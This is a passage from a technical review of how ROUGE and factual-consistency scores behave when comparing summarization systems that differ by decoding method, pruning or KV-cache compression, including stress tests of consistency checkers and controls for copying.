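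Soetedjo and colleagues collected human ratings for BART summaries of 50 CNN/Daily Mail articles. They tested a fuller version of their method, which also favours candidates that agree with other summaries from the same model. The average factuality rating on a five-point scale was 4.79 for the standard output, 4.87 for the method using FENICE and 4.77 using FIZZ. Fifty articles are too few to distinguish averages this close.

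In one of the paper's examples, reranking replaced one factual error with another. The article describes a baby who spent 22 hours under rubble after an earthquake in Nepal. The standard summary wrongly said that soldiers had searched for 22 hours. The summary selected using FIZZ wrongly said that the father had searched for 22 hours before calling the army.

### Context-aware decoding

Another way to improve consistency is to make the model rely more on the article and less on what it learned in training. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, runs the model twice at each step, once with the article and once without it. Each word then gets a weight of

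p(with article) × [p(with article) ÷ p(without article)]^α

The program rescales these weights so that they add up to 1. A larger α gives the article more influence, and α = 0 is ordinary decoding. With α = 0.5, the bridge example might look like this:

| Next word | With article | Without article | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| six | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| several | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.04 |

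The article makes "six" four times as probable, so "six" overtakes "two". The method doesn't use a consistency score to choose words, so such scores are more trustworthy for evaluating it.

Shi and colleagues compared context-aware decoding with nucleus sampling on eight models and two news datasets. Context-aware decoding scored higher in all 16 comparisons on both ROUGE-L and FactKB, a trained classifier of factual consistency.

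Xu (2023), in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, repeated the test with a mostly different set of eight models and found less agreement. On XSum, average ROUGE-L went from 19.7 to 19.9 while FactKB went from 50.1 to 58.0. The changes for individual models were:

| Model | Change in ROUGE-L | Change in FactKB |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | +0.1 | +14.9 |
| MPT 7B Instruct | −0.5 | +11.1 |
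| Llama 2 7B | +0.3 | +10.9 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.4 | +8.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −0.5 | +7.7 |
| MPT 7B | +0.3 | +7.4 |
| Flan-T5 XL | +1.0 | +2.3 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | +1.1 | +0.1 |

The two models that gained most on ROUGE-L gained least on FactKB. Someone choosing by ROUGE-L would have rejected the method on three models, even though their FactKB scores rose by 8 to 11 points. The two metrics sometimes diverged more on summaries written to answer a question. With Flan-T5 XXL on a collection of debates, ROUGE-L fell from 18.6 to 14.5 while FactKB rose from 33.9 to 43.0.

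Both papers evaluate summaries with automatic scores only, so it isn't certain that readers would notice the improvement. The method also slowed generation in Xu's test, from 0.042 to 0.077 seconds per token.

### Where ROUGE does separate decoding methods

ROUGE reliably detects the damage done by random sampling. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, switching from beam search to sampling at a temperature of 1 lowered ROUGE-L by 5 to 8 points and AlignScore by 19 to 36. Wan and colleagues found that ROUGE-L on BART was 3.3 and 5.0 points lower with nucleus sampling than with greedy decoding, and people also found more errors in the sampled summaries. Their XSum figure for sampling on BART is doubtful, because ROUGE-L stayed near 31 even at a threshold of 0.1, where the output should nearly match greedy decoding's. On Pegasus, ROUGE-L fell gradually from 38.5 to 33.8 as the threshold rose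 from 0.1 to 0.9, as expected.

ROUGE scores also rose substantially with context-aware decoding on models without instruction training. In Shi and colleagues' tests on CNN/Daily Mail, these models gained 3 to 6 ROUGE-L points, while two instruction-trained Flan-T5 models gained only 0.6 and 1.7.

Smaller ROUGE gaps sometimes favour the better method too. Choi and colleagues used Llama 2 to summarise Reddit posts with five decoding methods, and ROUGE-L ranged only from 22.8 to 24.6. It still ranked nine of the ten pairs of methods in the same order as AlignScore, including two of the three pairs less than half a point apart. But for Mistral on XSum, ROUGE was half a point higher for greedy decoding, while AlignScore was 6 points higher for beam search. ROUGE alone can't show whether a small gap favours the better method.

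## Experiments that compress the model or its memory

Compression experiments usually keep the decoding method fixed and shrink something else, such as the model's weights or its stored record of the text it has read. In one large test, deleting half of a model's weights had mixed and mostly small effects on ROUGE, while automatic consistency scores improved in almost every case. Human readers checked two of the models, and for one of them they also found fewer unsupported statements after pruning, but more omissions and repetition. When systems discard 90% of the stored record, ROUGE falls sharply, but when they discard 10%, competing methods get nearly the same ROUGE scores.

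### Deleting half the weights

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, which saves memory and lets suitable hardware skip part of the calculation. A pruning method gives each weight an importance score and deletes the weights with the lowest scores. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, started with three methods:

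- Magnitude pruning scores a weight by its size alone.
- Wanda multiplies the weight's size by the size of the inputs that the weight acts on.
- SparseGPT estimates how much each deletion would change the layer's output, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

Suppose pruning must remove two of four neighbouring weights, 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. Magnitude pruning removes −0.1 and 0.2. If the inputs to the second weight are ten times as large as the inputs to the others, Wanda's scores are 0.9, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2, so it removes 0.4 and 0.2. This pattern of two deletions in every group of four is called 2:4 sparsity, and some Nvidia chips can use it to run faster. The study also tested 50% pruning with no fixed pattern.

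Seven models entered the study. Chrysostomou and colleagues dropped two of them, along with magnitude pruning, because the pruned versions had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. That left Llama-2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion weights), Mistral 7B and OPT-IML 30B. Each model summarised every document with three different prompts, using greedy decoding. The 1,183 documents came from five datasets:

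| Dataset | Documents | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Polytope | 634 | CNN/Daily Mail news |
| FactCC | 311 | CNN/Daily Mail news |
| SummEval | 100 | CNN/Daily Mail news |
| Legal Contracts | 85 | Terms of service |
| RCT | 53 | Abstracts of medical trials |

### What ROUGE and the consistency scores registered

The researchers compared the summaries with the references using ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. Five models, five datasets and four scores give 100 comparisons for each pruning method. With 2:4 sparsity, the pruned models' scores changed as follows:

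| Pruning method | Significantly higher | Significantly lower | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | 19 | 11 | 70 |
| Wanda | 20 | 26 | 54 |

If pruning had no effect, chance would produce about five significant results in 100, so some of these differences are probably real. But they go in both directions, and the four scores are not independent, because they all measure the same summaries. Someone with only this table would conclude that SparseGPT does no clear harm and that Wanda may do a little.

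Chrysostomou and colleagues measured consistency with the source using HaRiM+ and both versions of SummaC, which score entailment sentence by sentence. HaRiM+ compares how probable each summary word is with and without the source. A word that is just as probable without the source may have come from patterns the model learned in training rather than from the document. The pruned model scored significantly better in 284 of the 300 comparisons across both pruning methods and both pruning patterns.

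The paper reports these results as a "hallucination risk ratio", which is easy to misread:

ratio = original model's score ÷ pruned model's score

Despite the name, the scores in this formula rise as summaries become more consistent, so a ratio below 1 favours the pruned model. For example, if the original model scores 0.40 on SummaC and the pruned one 0.50, the ratio is 0.80. A ratio of 0.5 means the pruned model's consistency score is twice as high, not that the model makes half as many errors.

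The SummEval articles include some very close ROUGE scores. These are the results for SparseGPT with 2:4 sparsity:

| Model | ROUGE-1, original | ROUGE-1, pruned | SummaC-ZS ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 40.39 | 38.77 | 0.49 |
| Llama-2 13B | 40.36 | 40.55 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2 70B | 41.52 | 41.58 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.94 | 43.77 | 0.79 |
| OPT-IML 30B | 51.93 | 50.00 | 0.86 |

(The paper's text gives 0.55 for Llama-2 7B, but its table has 0.49.) Pruning changed ROUGE-1 by less than 0.2 points for Llama-2 13B, Llama-2 70B and Mistral, but the original models' SummaC scores were 56%, 70% and 79% of the pruned models' scores, respectively.

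These pairs may not strictly be near-identical systems, because the study didn't measure how much wording the original and pruned summaries share. The Llama-2 7B summaries must differ quite a lot, because pruning lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.6 points but raised ROUGE-2 from 18.7 to 23.0. The two scores therefore rank the original and pruned models in opposite orders.

A higher consistency score didn't always come with a better summary. On the FactCC articles, Llama-2 7B pruned with Wanda had the lowest ratio in the study, 0.39, but its ROUGE-L fell from 11.5 to 9.5. On the medical abstracts, Wanda cut OPT-IML 30B's BERTScore from 83.1 to 70.6, the lowest in the study, so some of its output was probably badly broken. Yet its ROUGE-1 rose from 24.6 to 31.6, and its SummaC-ZS ratio was 0.77, which also favours the pruned model.

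### What readers noticed

Chrysostomou and colleagues then asked people to compare summaries of 100 news articles. They chose Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, which had gained the most and the least on the automatic consistency scores, and the versions of both that SparseGPT had pruned to 2:4 sparsity. Two people read each pair of summaries without knowing which model had written which, and a third settled disagreements. The numbers show how often they picked each model's summary:

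| Which summary... | Llama-2 7B, original | Llama-2 7B, pruned | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains more hallucinations? | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| omits more crucial information? | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| is more repetitive? | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| is closer in meaning to the source? | 28 | 21 | 31 | 23 |

The readers chose between two summaries, so these results are not error rates. For Llama-2 7B, they picked neither summary as worse for hallucinations in 55 of the 100 pairs, which could mean both were accurate or both were equally wrong.

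If pruning made no difference, a split as uneven as 31 to 14 would occur about 2% of the time, so the improvement for Llama-2 7B is probably real. The figure is about 1% for the omissions and 0.4% for the repetition. Mistral's split of 12 to 10 on hallucinations could easily be chance. The readers also picked the original models' summaries more often as closer in meaning to the source. Neither gap is large enough to rule out chance, but neither suggests that pruning improved the summaries overall.

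The human check therefore supports the consistency scores on Llama-2 7B, but it also revealed problems that those scores miss. An entailment score ignores omissions, and it doesn't penalise repetition because a true sentence gets the same high score the second time. One summary in the study correctly gave the expected auction price of 13 letters as $300,000 to $600,000, then repeated it two sentences later.

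Pruned language models still made factual errors. In one article, a model on the television show *The Price Is Right* accidentally revealed the correct answer, but a pruned language model's summary attributed this to the contestant.

### Why pruned models may be more consistent

Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes some of the facts stored in a model's weights, which makes it rely more on the document. To test this, they calculated ROUGE between each summary and its source instead of its reference. Models with half their weights deleted generally shared more wording with the source than unpruned models did. Copied text is usually consistent with its source, so extra copying can raise an entailment score even if the model understands the document no better.

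Copying might also explain the conflicting ROUGE scores for Llama-2 7B. CNN/Daily Mail highlights often reuse the article's phrases, so a summary that copies more could gain matching word pairs while losing matching single words.

The researchers also pruned the models in steps from 10% to 50%. For Mistral with SparseGPT, the correlation between overlap with the source and the risk ratio reached −0.97, so consistency scores rose almost in step with copying. This is weak evidence that copying caused the improvement, because there were only a few pruning levels and any two quantities that change steadily with pruning will correlate.

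Copying explains the Llama-2 results less well. Overlap with the source fell until 30% of the weights were gone, then rose above its original level. For Llama-2 13B with Wanda, the SummaC-ZS ratio improved from 0.98 at 10% pruning to 0.90 at 30%, while overlap was still falling. It improved further to 0.73 at 50%, as overlap rose. Copying may account for much of the later improvement, but it can't easily account for the earlier one.

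### Deleting stored context

For each token a model reads, every layer adds a key and a value, both lists of numbers, to the key-value cache. To choose the next word, the model compares its current state with every stored key and turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1. It then uses those weights to average the values. A long document therefore takes up a lot of memory, and the model has to go through the whole cache again for every word it writes.

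Most cache compression methods delete entries that seem unimportant. SnapKV, for example, keeps the entries that receive the most attention from the last few tokens of the prompt. Other methods merge entries. The system in *Every Cache Entry Earns Its Place* (Tian, Liu and Wang, 2026) keeps important passages in full and represents less relevant ones with a few averaged entries. It ranked first in 25 of 32 tests, though that count doesn't show how large the gaps between systems were.

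Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, compared five existing deletion methods with a new one of their own. The new method estimates how much deleting an entry would change the model's probabilities for the next token. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for probabilities p before deletion and q after it is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the possible tokens. Suppose the model gives "close" a probability of 0.70, "shut" 0.20 and "repair" 0.10:

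| Probabilities after deletion | KL divergence | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68, 0.21, 0.11 | 0.001 | close |
| 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.21 | shut |

The method keeps the entries whose loss would cause large changes and deletes those whose loss would cause small ones.

One of the tests was GovReport, a collection of long government reports with summaries. The paper doesn't name the metric for this task, but LongBench, the benchmark that includes it, normally scores summaries with ROUGE-L. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, which scored 33.2 with its full cache. The columns show the share of the cache that each method deleted:

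| Method | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 32.6 | 32.9 | 33.0 | 31.6 | 30.7 |
| CAOTE | 32.0 | 32.5 | 32.4 | 31.0 | 28.7 |
| Expected Attention | 32.3 | 32.7 | 33.2 | 30.9 | 28.1 |
| KVzip | 32.3 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 29.6 | 27.3 |
| PyramidKV | 31.9 | 31.6 | 30.8 | 28.7 | 24.9 |
| SnapKV | 32.1 | 31.8 | 30.9 | 28.3 | 24.1 |

The gap between the best and worst methods grows from 0.7 points with 10% of the cache deleted to 6.6 points with 90% deleted. At 90%, SnapKV has lost more than a quarter of its original score, and damage that large can be detected without a more sensitive metric.

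Expected Attention scored 32.3 with a tenth of the cache removed and 33.2 with half removed, the same as with the full cache. Removing more of the cached document is unlikely to have improved the summaries. If a method's score can rise by 0.9 points when more of the cache is removed, a 0.7-point range among six methods is no basis for choosing one.

Other tasks in the same experiment responded more strongly to compression. In LongBench's passage retrieval test, the model has to work out which passage a given summary describes. With SnapKV, the scores were:

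| Share of cache deleted | GovReport | Passage retrieval (English) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 91.0 |
| 10% | 32.1 | 89.5 |
| 50% | 30.9 | 83.8 |
| 75% | 28.3 | 67.0 |
| 90% | 24.1 | 39.5 |

At 90% compression, the retrieval score has fallen by 57% and the GovReport score by 27%. The two scales aren't equivalent, because even a poor summary shares common words and the topic's main terms with its reference, which keeps its ROUGE score well above zero. For the same reason, ROUGE can make a heavily compressed model look better preserved than it is.

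Hwang and colleagues don't report a factual consistency score for any of their summaries, so their results can't show whether the methods that tie at 10% make the same number of factual errors.

Whether the software protects the beginning and end of the prompt can matter more than which deletion rule it uses. Garcia (2026), in *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need*, tested seven rules on question answering. When the program could delete the ends of the prompt, which usually contain the instructions and the question, every rule scored close to zero on six of the models. With 10% of the cache reserved for each end, a simple rule that deletes the least recently used entries recovered to between 69% and 90% of the reference score on seven models.

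With that protection, two well-known rules, H2O and SnapKV, had identical scores to three decimal places on the model Qwen2.5-3B. They use different formulas, but in this test they deleted the same entries, so no score could have separated them. These results are for question answering, though Garcia reports the same overall pattern on 40 news summaries.

### Measuring the change inside the model

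Some researchers supplement ROUGE with a measure of how much compression disturbs the model's internal calculations. Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *RCSTAT*, use the value error rate. For each generated token, let v be the weighted average of the values with the full cache and v′ the same average after deletion. The error rate is the average of

‖v − v′‖ ÷ ‖v‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The calculation uses the model's last layer.

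Suppose the cache has three entries with values 10, 20 and 40 and attention weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted average is 6 + 6 + 4 = 16. If a method deletes the third entry, the other two weights grow to 0.67 and 0.33 to keep the sum at 1, and the average becomes 13.3. The relative error is 2.7/16, or 0.17. Deleting an entry with a small weight can still change the average noticeably if its value is far from the others.

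Mahapatra and colleagues tested their own method, RCStat, on 200 examples from QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts with summaries that answer a specific request. RCStat compares the raw attention scores that source tokens receive with those that the last tokens of the prompt give one another. It also lets each attention head (one of the parallel units that calculate attention in a layer) delete a different share of its entries. With TOVA, an existing method, for comparison, the value error rates were:

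| Model | Method | 50% deleted | 60% deleted | 70% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | TOVA | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RCStat | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TOVA | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RCStat | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

RCStat also had the best ROUGE-L scores for a given amount of compression, but the older methods ranked differently on ROUGE-L than on value error. Mahapatra and colleagues say this is because ROUGE measures only overlap in the output. They add that after losing 80% to 90% of its cache, a model may answer from what it learned in training instead of the document. Such an answer can still share words with the reference.

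The value error rate can detect a change even when the compressed model writes exactly the same summary. It is useful to engineers who want to preserve a model's behaviour, but it doesn't measure quality. If the original model misreports a number, a compressed copy with no value error will misreport it too. In the pruning study, Llama-2 7B changed considerably when it lost half its weights, but readers found fewer hallucinations in its summaries. A measure of closeness to the original would have counted all of that change as damage.

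### Factuality and coverage with a tenth of the cache

In *Compression Does Not End at Selection*, Hong and Zhang (2026) measured accuracy and coverage more directly. Entries that survive deletion from the cache normally keep their old position numbers, which leaves large gaps between them. Hong and Zhang propose renumbering these entries consecutively, which changes their positions but not the information in the cache.

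They asked Llama 3.1 8B to summarise 24 blogs, reports, news stories, dialogues and academic articles. SnapKV kept 10% of the cache for each source text. A larger language model then graded the summaries from 0 to 1 without knowing which version had produced them:

| Measure | Full cache | 10% kept | 10% kept and renumbered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Coverage | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
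| Overall quality | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Repeated four-token sequences | 18% | 20% | 25% |

Deleting 90% of the cache lowered the judged scores for factuality by a quarter and for coverage by a fifth. Hwang and colleagues tested the same deletion method at the same setting on the same size of Llama 3.1, and the ROUGE score on GovReport fell by 27%. The documents were different, but ROUGE and the judged scores both fell sharply.

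The two compressed versions are nearly tied, and the sample is too small to say much about the remaining differences. The coverage gap, 0.0104 before rounding, totals only a quarter of a point across all 24 summaries, so a slightly different grade for one summary could produce it. Renumbering raised overall quality from 0.67 to 0.77 on blogs and lowered it from 0.67 to 0.62 on academic articles, though there were only four blogs and six articles. These changes partly offset each other in the average.

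In the paper's main experiments, which tested memory of long conversations, renumbering improved the results in 32 of 36 comparisons. Either it helps less with summaries, or 24 summaries were too few to detect the benefit.

Hong and Zhang don't report ROUGE for these summaries and tested only one level of compression. Mahapatra and colleagues report ROUGE and internal error but not factuality. So none of these three cache studies tests whether factual errors increase under the mild compression where ROUGE scores are close.

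### Quantization and prompt compression

The pruning results may not apply to quantization, which Chrysostomou and colleagues left for future work. Their pruned models lost half their weights, whereas quantization keeps a rounded version of each weight. If the pruned models became more consistent partly because they copied more, there is no particular reason to expect the same gain from rounding. Kurtić and colleagues compared quantized models' answers with the originals', but they measured changes in wording, not in accuracy.

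Prompt compression leaves two texts that an entailment score could use as its source, the full article and the shortened prompt. Suppose an article says "The council did not vote to close the bridge" and a program shortens this to "council vote close bridge" before the model reads it. The model may then write "The council voted to close the bridge". An entailment score that used the shortened prompt would probably accept this sentence, although the article contradicts it. The score has to use the full article, even though the model never read it.

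## Stress tests of factual consistency scores

Benchmarks compare a checker's verdicts with human labels on many unrelated summaries. A stress test edits one summary in a known way and records how much the score changes. This is closer to the problem of comparing near-identical systems, whose summaries may differ by only a few words. The score should rise when an edit removes an error and stay the same when only the wording changes, but several widely used scores don't do this reliably.

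### Corrections and harmless edits

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six scores. Four were SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck and QuestEval. The fifth, UniEval, puts yes-or-no questions about a text to a trained model. For the sixth, they prompted GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, to grade each summary.

They used pairs of flawed and corrected summaries from GenAudit, a dataset in which people corrected language models' errors with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the flawed summaries in ways that shouldn't affect the facts, such as swapping in synonyms, reordering sentences or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source.

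Only GPT-4o-mini consistently gave the corrected summaries higher scores and changed its scores little after harmless edits, though it sometimes relies on its own knowledge instead of the source. QuestEval's scores didn't rise meaningfully after corrections, and SummaC-Conv's didn't rise either. With SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval, adding an irrelevant source sentence without correcting the error often raised the score at least as much as correcting it did.

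SummaC-Conv did well on its own benchmark, but the good and bad summaries in a benchmark also differ in other ways, such as how much they copy. To see how far such surface differences go, Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small neural network to predict the human labels from surface features alone. These included the overlap in word pairs between summary and source, the share of the summary's names that occur in the source, and how much shorter the summary is. They then sorted the test summaries into three groups:

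- Easy: the network was confident and right.
- Medium: the network was unsure.
- Hard: the network was confident and wrong.

All six scores did best on the easy summaries and worse on the hard ones, and QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply. Part of this drop may come from mistakes in the human labels. Mislabelled summaries would tend to land in the hard group because a sensible prediction would be marked wrong.

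Still, the hard group is probably the better guide for comparing near-identical systems. If one version outputs "300 jobs" and the other "900 jobs", their summaries have almost the same surface features, so a checker that depends on those features can't distinguish them.

### Empty phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace also found that word pairs such as "document discusses" were typical of high-scoring summaries. The two phrases they built from these pairs, which had no factual content, were "the document discusses" and a sentence saying that the summary entails the information in the document. With SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval, either phrase on its own scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries, on a scale of 0 to 1. Adding a phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction. The gain was often larger than the gap between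 summaries from large models such as GPT-4 and small ones such as Llama-7B. GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed.

The paper's examples, which it describes as cherry-picked, suggest where the increase comes from:

| Score | Original sentence | Phrase alone | Average of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
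| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

For MiniCheck and UniEval, averaging explains the whole increase. Taking the lowest sentence score instead would have left the MiniCheck example at 0.005. For AlignScore and SummaC-Conv, the combined score is higher than the average, so the phrase must also have raised the score in some other way.

Real summaries don't end with such phrases, but language models often begin summaries with "The article discusses". If a compressed model drops this opening from a fifth of its summaries, and each of those scores 0.1 lower, the system's average falls by 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. In the earlier example, getting a number wrong in 5% of three-sentence summaries lowered the average by 1.5 points. A harmless change in wording could therefore affect the average more than a real loss of accuracy, although an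 opening that leads into content may have a smaller effect than an empty phrase. As with other consistent differences in style, testing more documents wouldn't remove the misleading gap.

### Long documents

The same problems appear with longer texts. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six scores on summaries of 260 science fiction texts and 351 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and on 100 answers, each drawn from several computer science papers. The sources averaged between 6,100 and 14,700 tokens, too long for most of the checkers. So for each summary sentence, a program found the most similar source sentences, added their neighbours and scored the summary sentence against each resulting passage. It combined the results as SummaC-ZS does.

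GPT-4o edited every summary in seven ways that were supposed to preserve its meaning. The average scores for the court judgments were:

| Edit | MiniCheck | UniEval | AlignScore | SummaC-ZS | SummaC-Conv | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Synonyms | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
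| Simpler sentences | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Less varied vocabulary | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Shorter text | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Added source sentence | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Equivalent negation | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

MiniCheck was the steadiest, changing by no more than 0.01 on five of the seven edits. Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore by 0.14 and SummaC-Conv by 0.12, over a third of SummaC-Conv's original score. BARTScore, which measures how probable the summary is under a language model given the source, fell on every edit except the added sentence. The changes were largest for the court judgments and smallest for the scientific answers, perhaps because several papers often state the same fact.

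MiniCheck and UniEval both lost more than half their score on equivalent negations, which are meant to restate a sentence using words such as "not" without changing its meaning. But some of these edits did change the meaning. One published example turns a statement that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics into a statement that they do not. Mujahid and colleagues compared the edited summaries with the originals using an entailment model, which labelled 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradictions, compared with at most about 5% for any other type of edit. They argue that a sentence-by-sentence check can misread a negation that makes sense in the whole summary, but nobody checked the edits by hand.

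Much of the drop may therefore have been correct. Ramprasad and Wallace also found that MiniCheck and UniEval mishandle negation. They give a sound example, in which a sentence saying that the author mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day is edited to say that the author did not realise the test was not on that day. The weakness is probably real, but its size is unclear.

Mujahid and colleagues also measured how closely each summary sentence resembled the source as a whole, by averaging its similarity to every source sentence. Sentences with a high average tend to be broad claims with evidence scattered through the document. Scores fell as this average rose for the court judgments and, to a lesser extent, the stories, though MiniCheck and UniEval scores changed less than the others. For the scientific answers, many scores rose instead.

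People wrote the summaries in this test, so the researchers interpret the lower scores as a failure of the metrics. But the test had no human labels, so the broad claims may instead have been wrong more often. If the researchers are right, a model that starts writing more general sentences could lose points without becoming less accurate.

The search settings also affect the scores. For the court judgments, AlignScore averaged 0.36 when the program compared each summary sentence with single source sentences, and 0.64 when it included two neighbouring sentences on each side. SummaC-ZS rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. Comparing two systems requires the same settings for both, as with ROUGE.

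### How realistic the edits are

One objection is that odd scores are to be expected, because the edited summaries are unlike anything the checkers saw in training. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people present these metrics as suitable for any document and summary. Their reply is strongest when a program uses the score to choose summaries or train a summariser, because the program will favour whatever raises the score, including text that only exploits the metric's quirks. It is weaker when the score is used to compare two versions of a model that nobody tuned to it.

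The tests are relevant to such a pair to the extent that their edits resemble the differences between the two versions. Synonyms and paraphrases do, since changing the decoding method or compressing a model can easily produce them. The GenAudit corrections are also realistic because they fix errors that language models made. Empty phrases and stacked negations are much less typical. The experiments also apply the same edit to every summary, whereas two versions of a model usually differ on only some documents and in mixed ways. A real system's average score should therefore shift less than the averages in these tests.

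Checkers can also do badly on unedited summaries. *FaithBench* (2024) tested them on human-labelled summaries by modern language models. The best balanced accuracy was 58% in the preprint and 62% in the published version. At that accuracy, a true gap of 5 percentage points between two systems would be measured as about 1 point. However, the benchmark includes only challenging examples, so these figures understate how well checkers do on ordinary summaries.

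### Why copying raises the score

Some weaknesses of entailment scores follow from their definition and would remain even with a perfect checker. A source always entails a sentence copied from it, so a system can raise its score by copying more. In the long-document test, the legal summaries averaged 4.2 sentences and scored 0.38 on SummaC-ZS. Adding a source sentence to each summary raised the score to 0.48, close to the 0.50 that averaging in one perfect sentence score would give.

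Copying also makes summaries more accurate. *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors become more frequent as models use more of their own wording. A higher consistency score may therefore reflect a real gain in accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the system has become better at paraphrasing or just copies more.

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, changed the amount of copying through the decoding method alone. For every copied passage of n words, they multiplied the summary's probability by

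2^(−n²/h²)

With h = 4, copying four words in a row halves the probability, and copying eight divides it by 16. A smaller h makes the penalty stronger, and inverting the formula turns it into a reward. People then checked one sentence from each of 600 summaries per setting. For the BART model on CNN/Daily Mail, the results were:

| Setting | ROUGE-L | Average copied passage | Accurate, according to people |
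|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying | 37.9 | 28.9 words | 94.8% |
| Ordinary decoding | 41.0 | 15.4 words | 91.2% |
| Mild penalty (h = 4) | 41.5 | 4.6 words | 87.0% |
| Strong penalty (h = 2) | 39.3 | 2.2 words | 76.7% |

The mild penalty raised ROUGE-L by half a point while accuracy fell by 4 percentage points, a drop that would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Anyone choosing by ROUGE would have picked the less accurate version. But readers found the summaries with the mild penalty more informative in 46.5% of comparisons and the ordinary ones in 36.5%, so choosing by consistency alone would have led to the version they found less informative.

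Some automatic scores exaggerate the benefit of copying. Dreyer and colleagues compared BART with an older pointer-generator system that copies nearly everything. People judged 92.5% of the older system's sentences accurate and 91.2% of BART's. FactCC scored the two systems 90.7 and 75.9, a gap of about 15 points compared with about one in the human judgments. DAE scored them 93.3 and 92.6, much closer to the human result.

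### Controlling for copying

The simplest precaution is to report how much each system copies, for example as the share of summary words that occur in the source and the average length of copied passages. If two systems copy equally, copying is unlikely to explain a difference in their consistency scores.

If one copies more, the question is how consistent the other would be if it copied just as much. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, answered this by building a set of control systems. They sorted the training examples by how much the reference summaries copied, split them into four equal groups and trained a separate BART model on each. Nothing in the training aimed at consistency. On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from a news article's first sentence, the controls gave these results for 200 articles:

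| Control model | Words found in the source | Faithful, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second group | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third group | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |

Copying alone raised faithfulness by 17 percentage points. A new method is a real improvement only if it beats the controls at its own level of copying. Drawing straight lines between neighbouring controls gives the following comparison:

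| System | Words found in the source | Faithful | Control at the same level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Training with DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation leaves out training examples that the model predicts very poorly, and the DAE method trains only on words that the DAE checker marks as supported. Both beat ordinary BART by at least 3 points, but neither beat the controls. Ladhak and colleagues' selector takes the four control models' summaries, keeps those that pass a checker, and picks the one with the least copying. It beat the controls, but with 200 articles a difference of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance.

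Summaries can be accurate without copying heavily. When the researchers used the human labels to pick the best of the four control summaries for each article, 98% of the chosen summaries were faithful, and only 63.6% of their words came from the source.

One can compare two versions of a model without training four new models, by running the original with several strengths of the copying penalty or reward, plotting consistency against copying, and seeing whether the new version lies above the line. The same checker should score every point, because checkers differ in how strongly they respond to copying.

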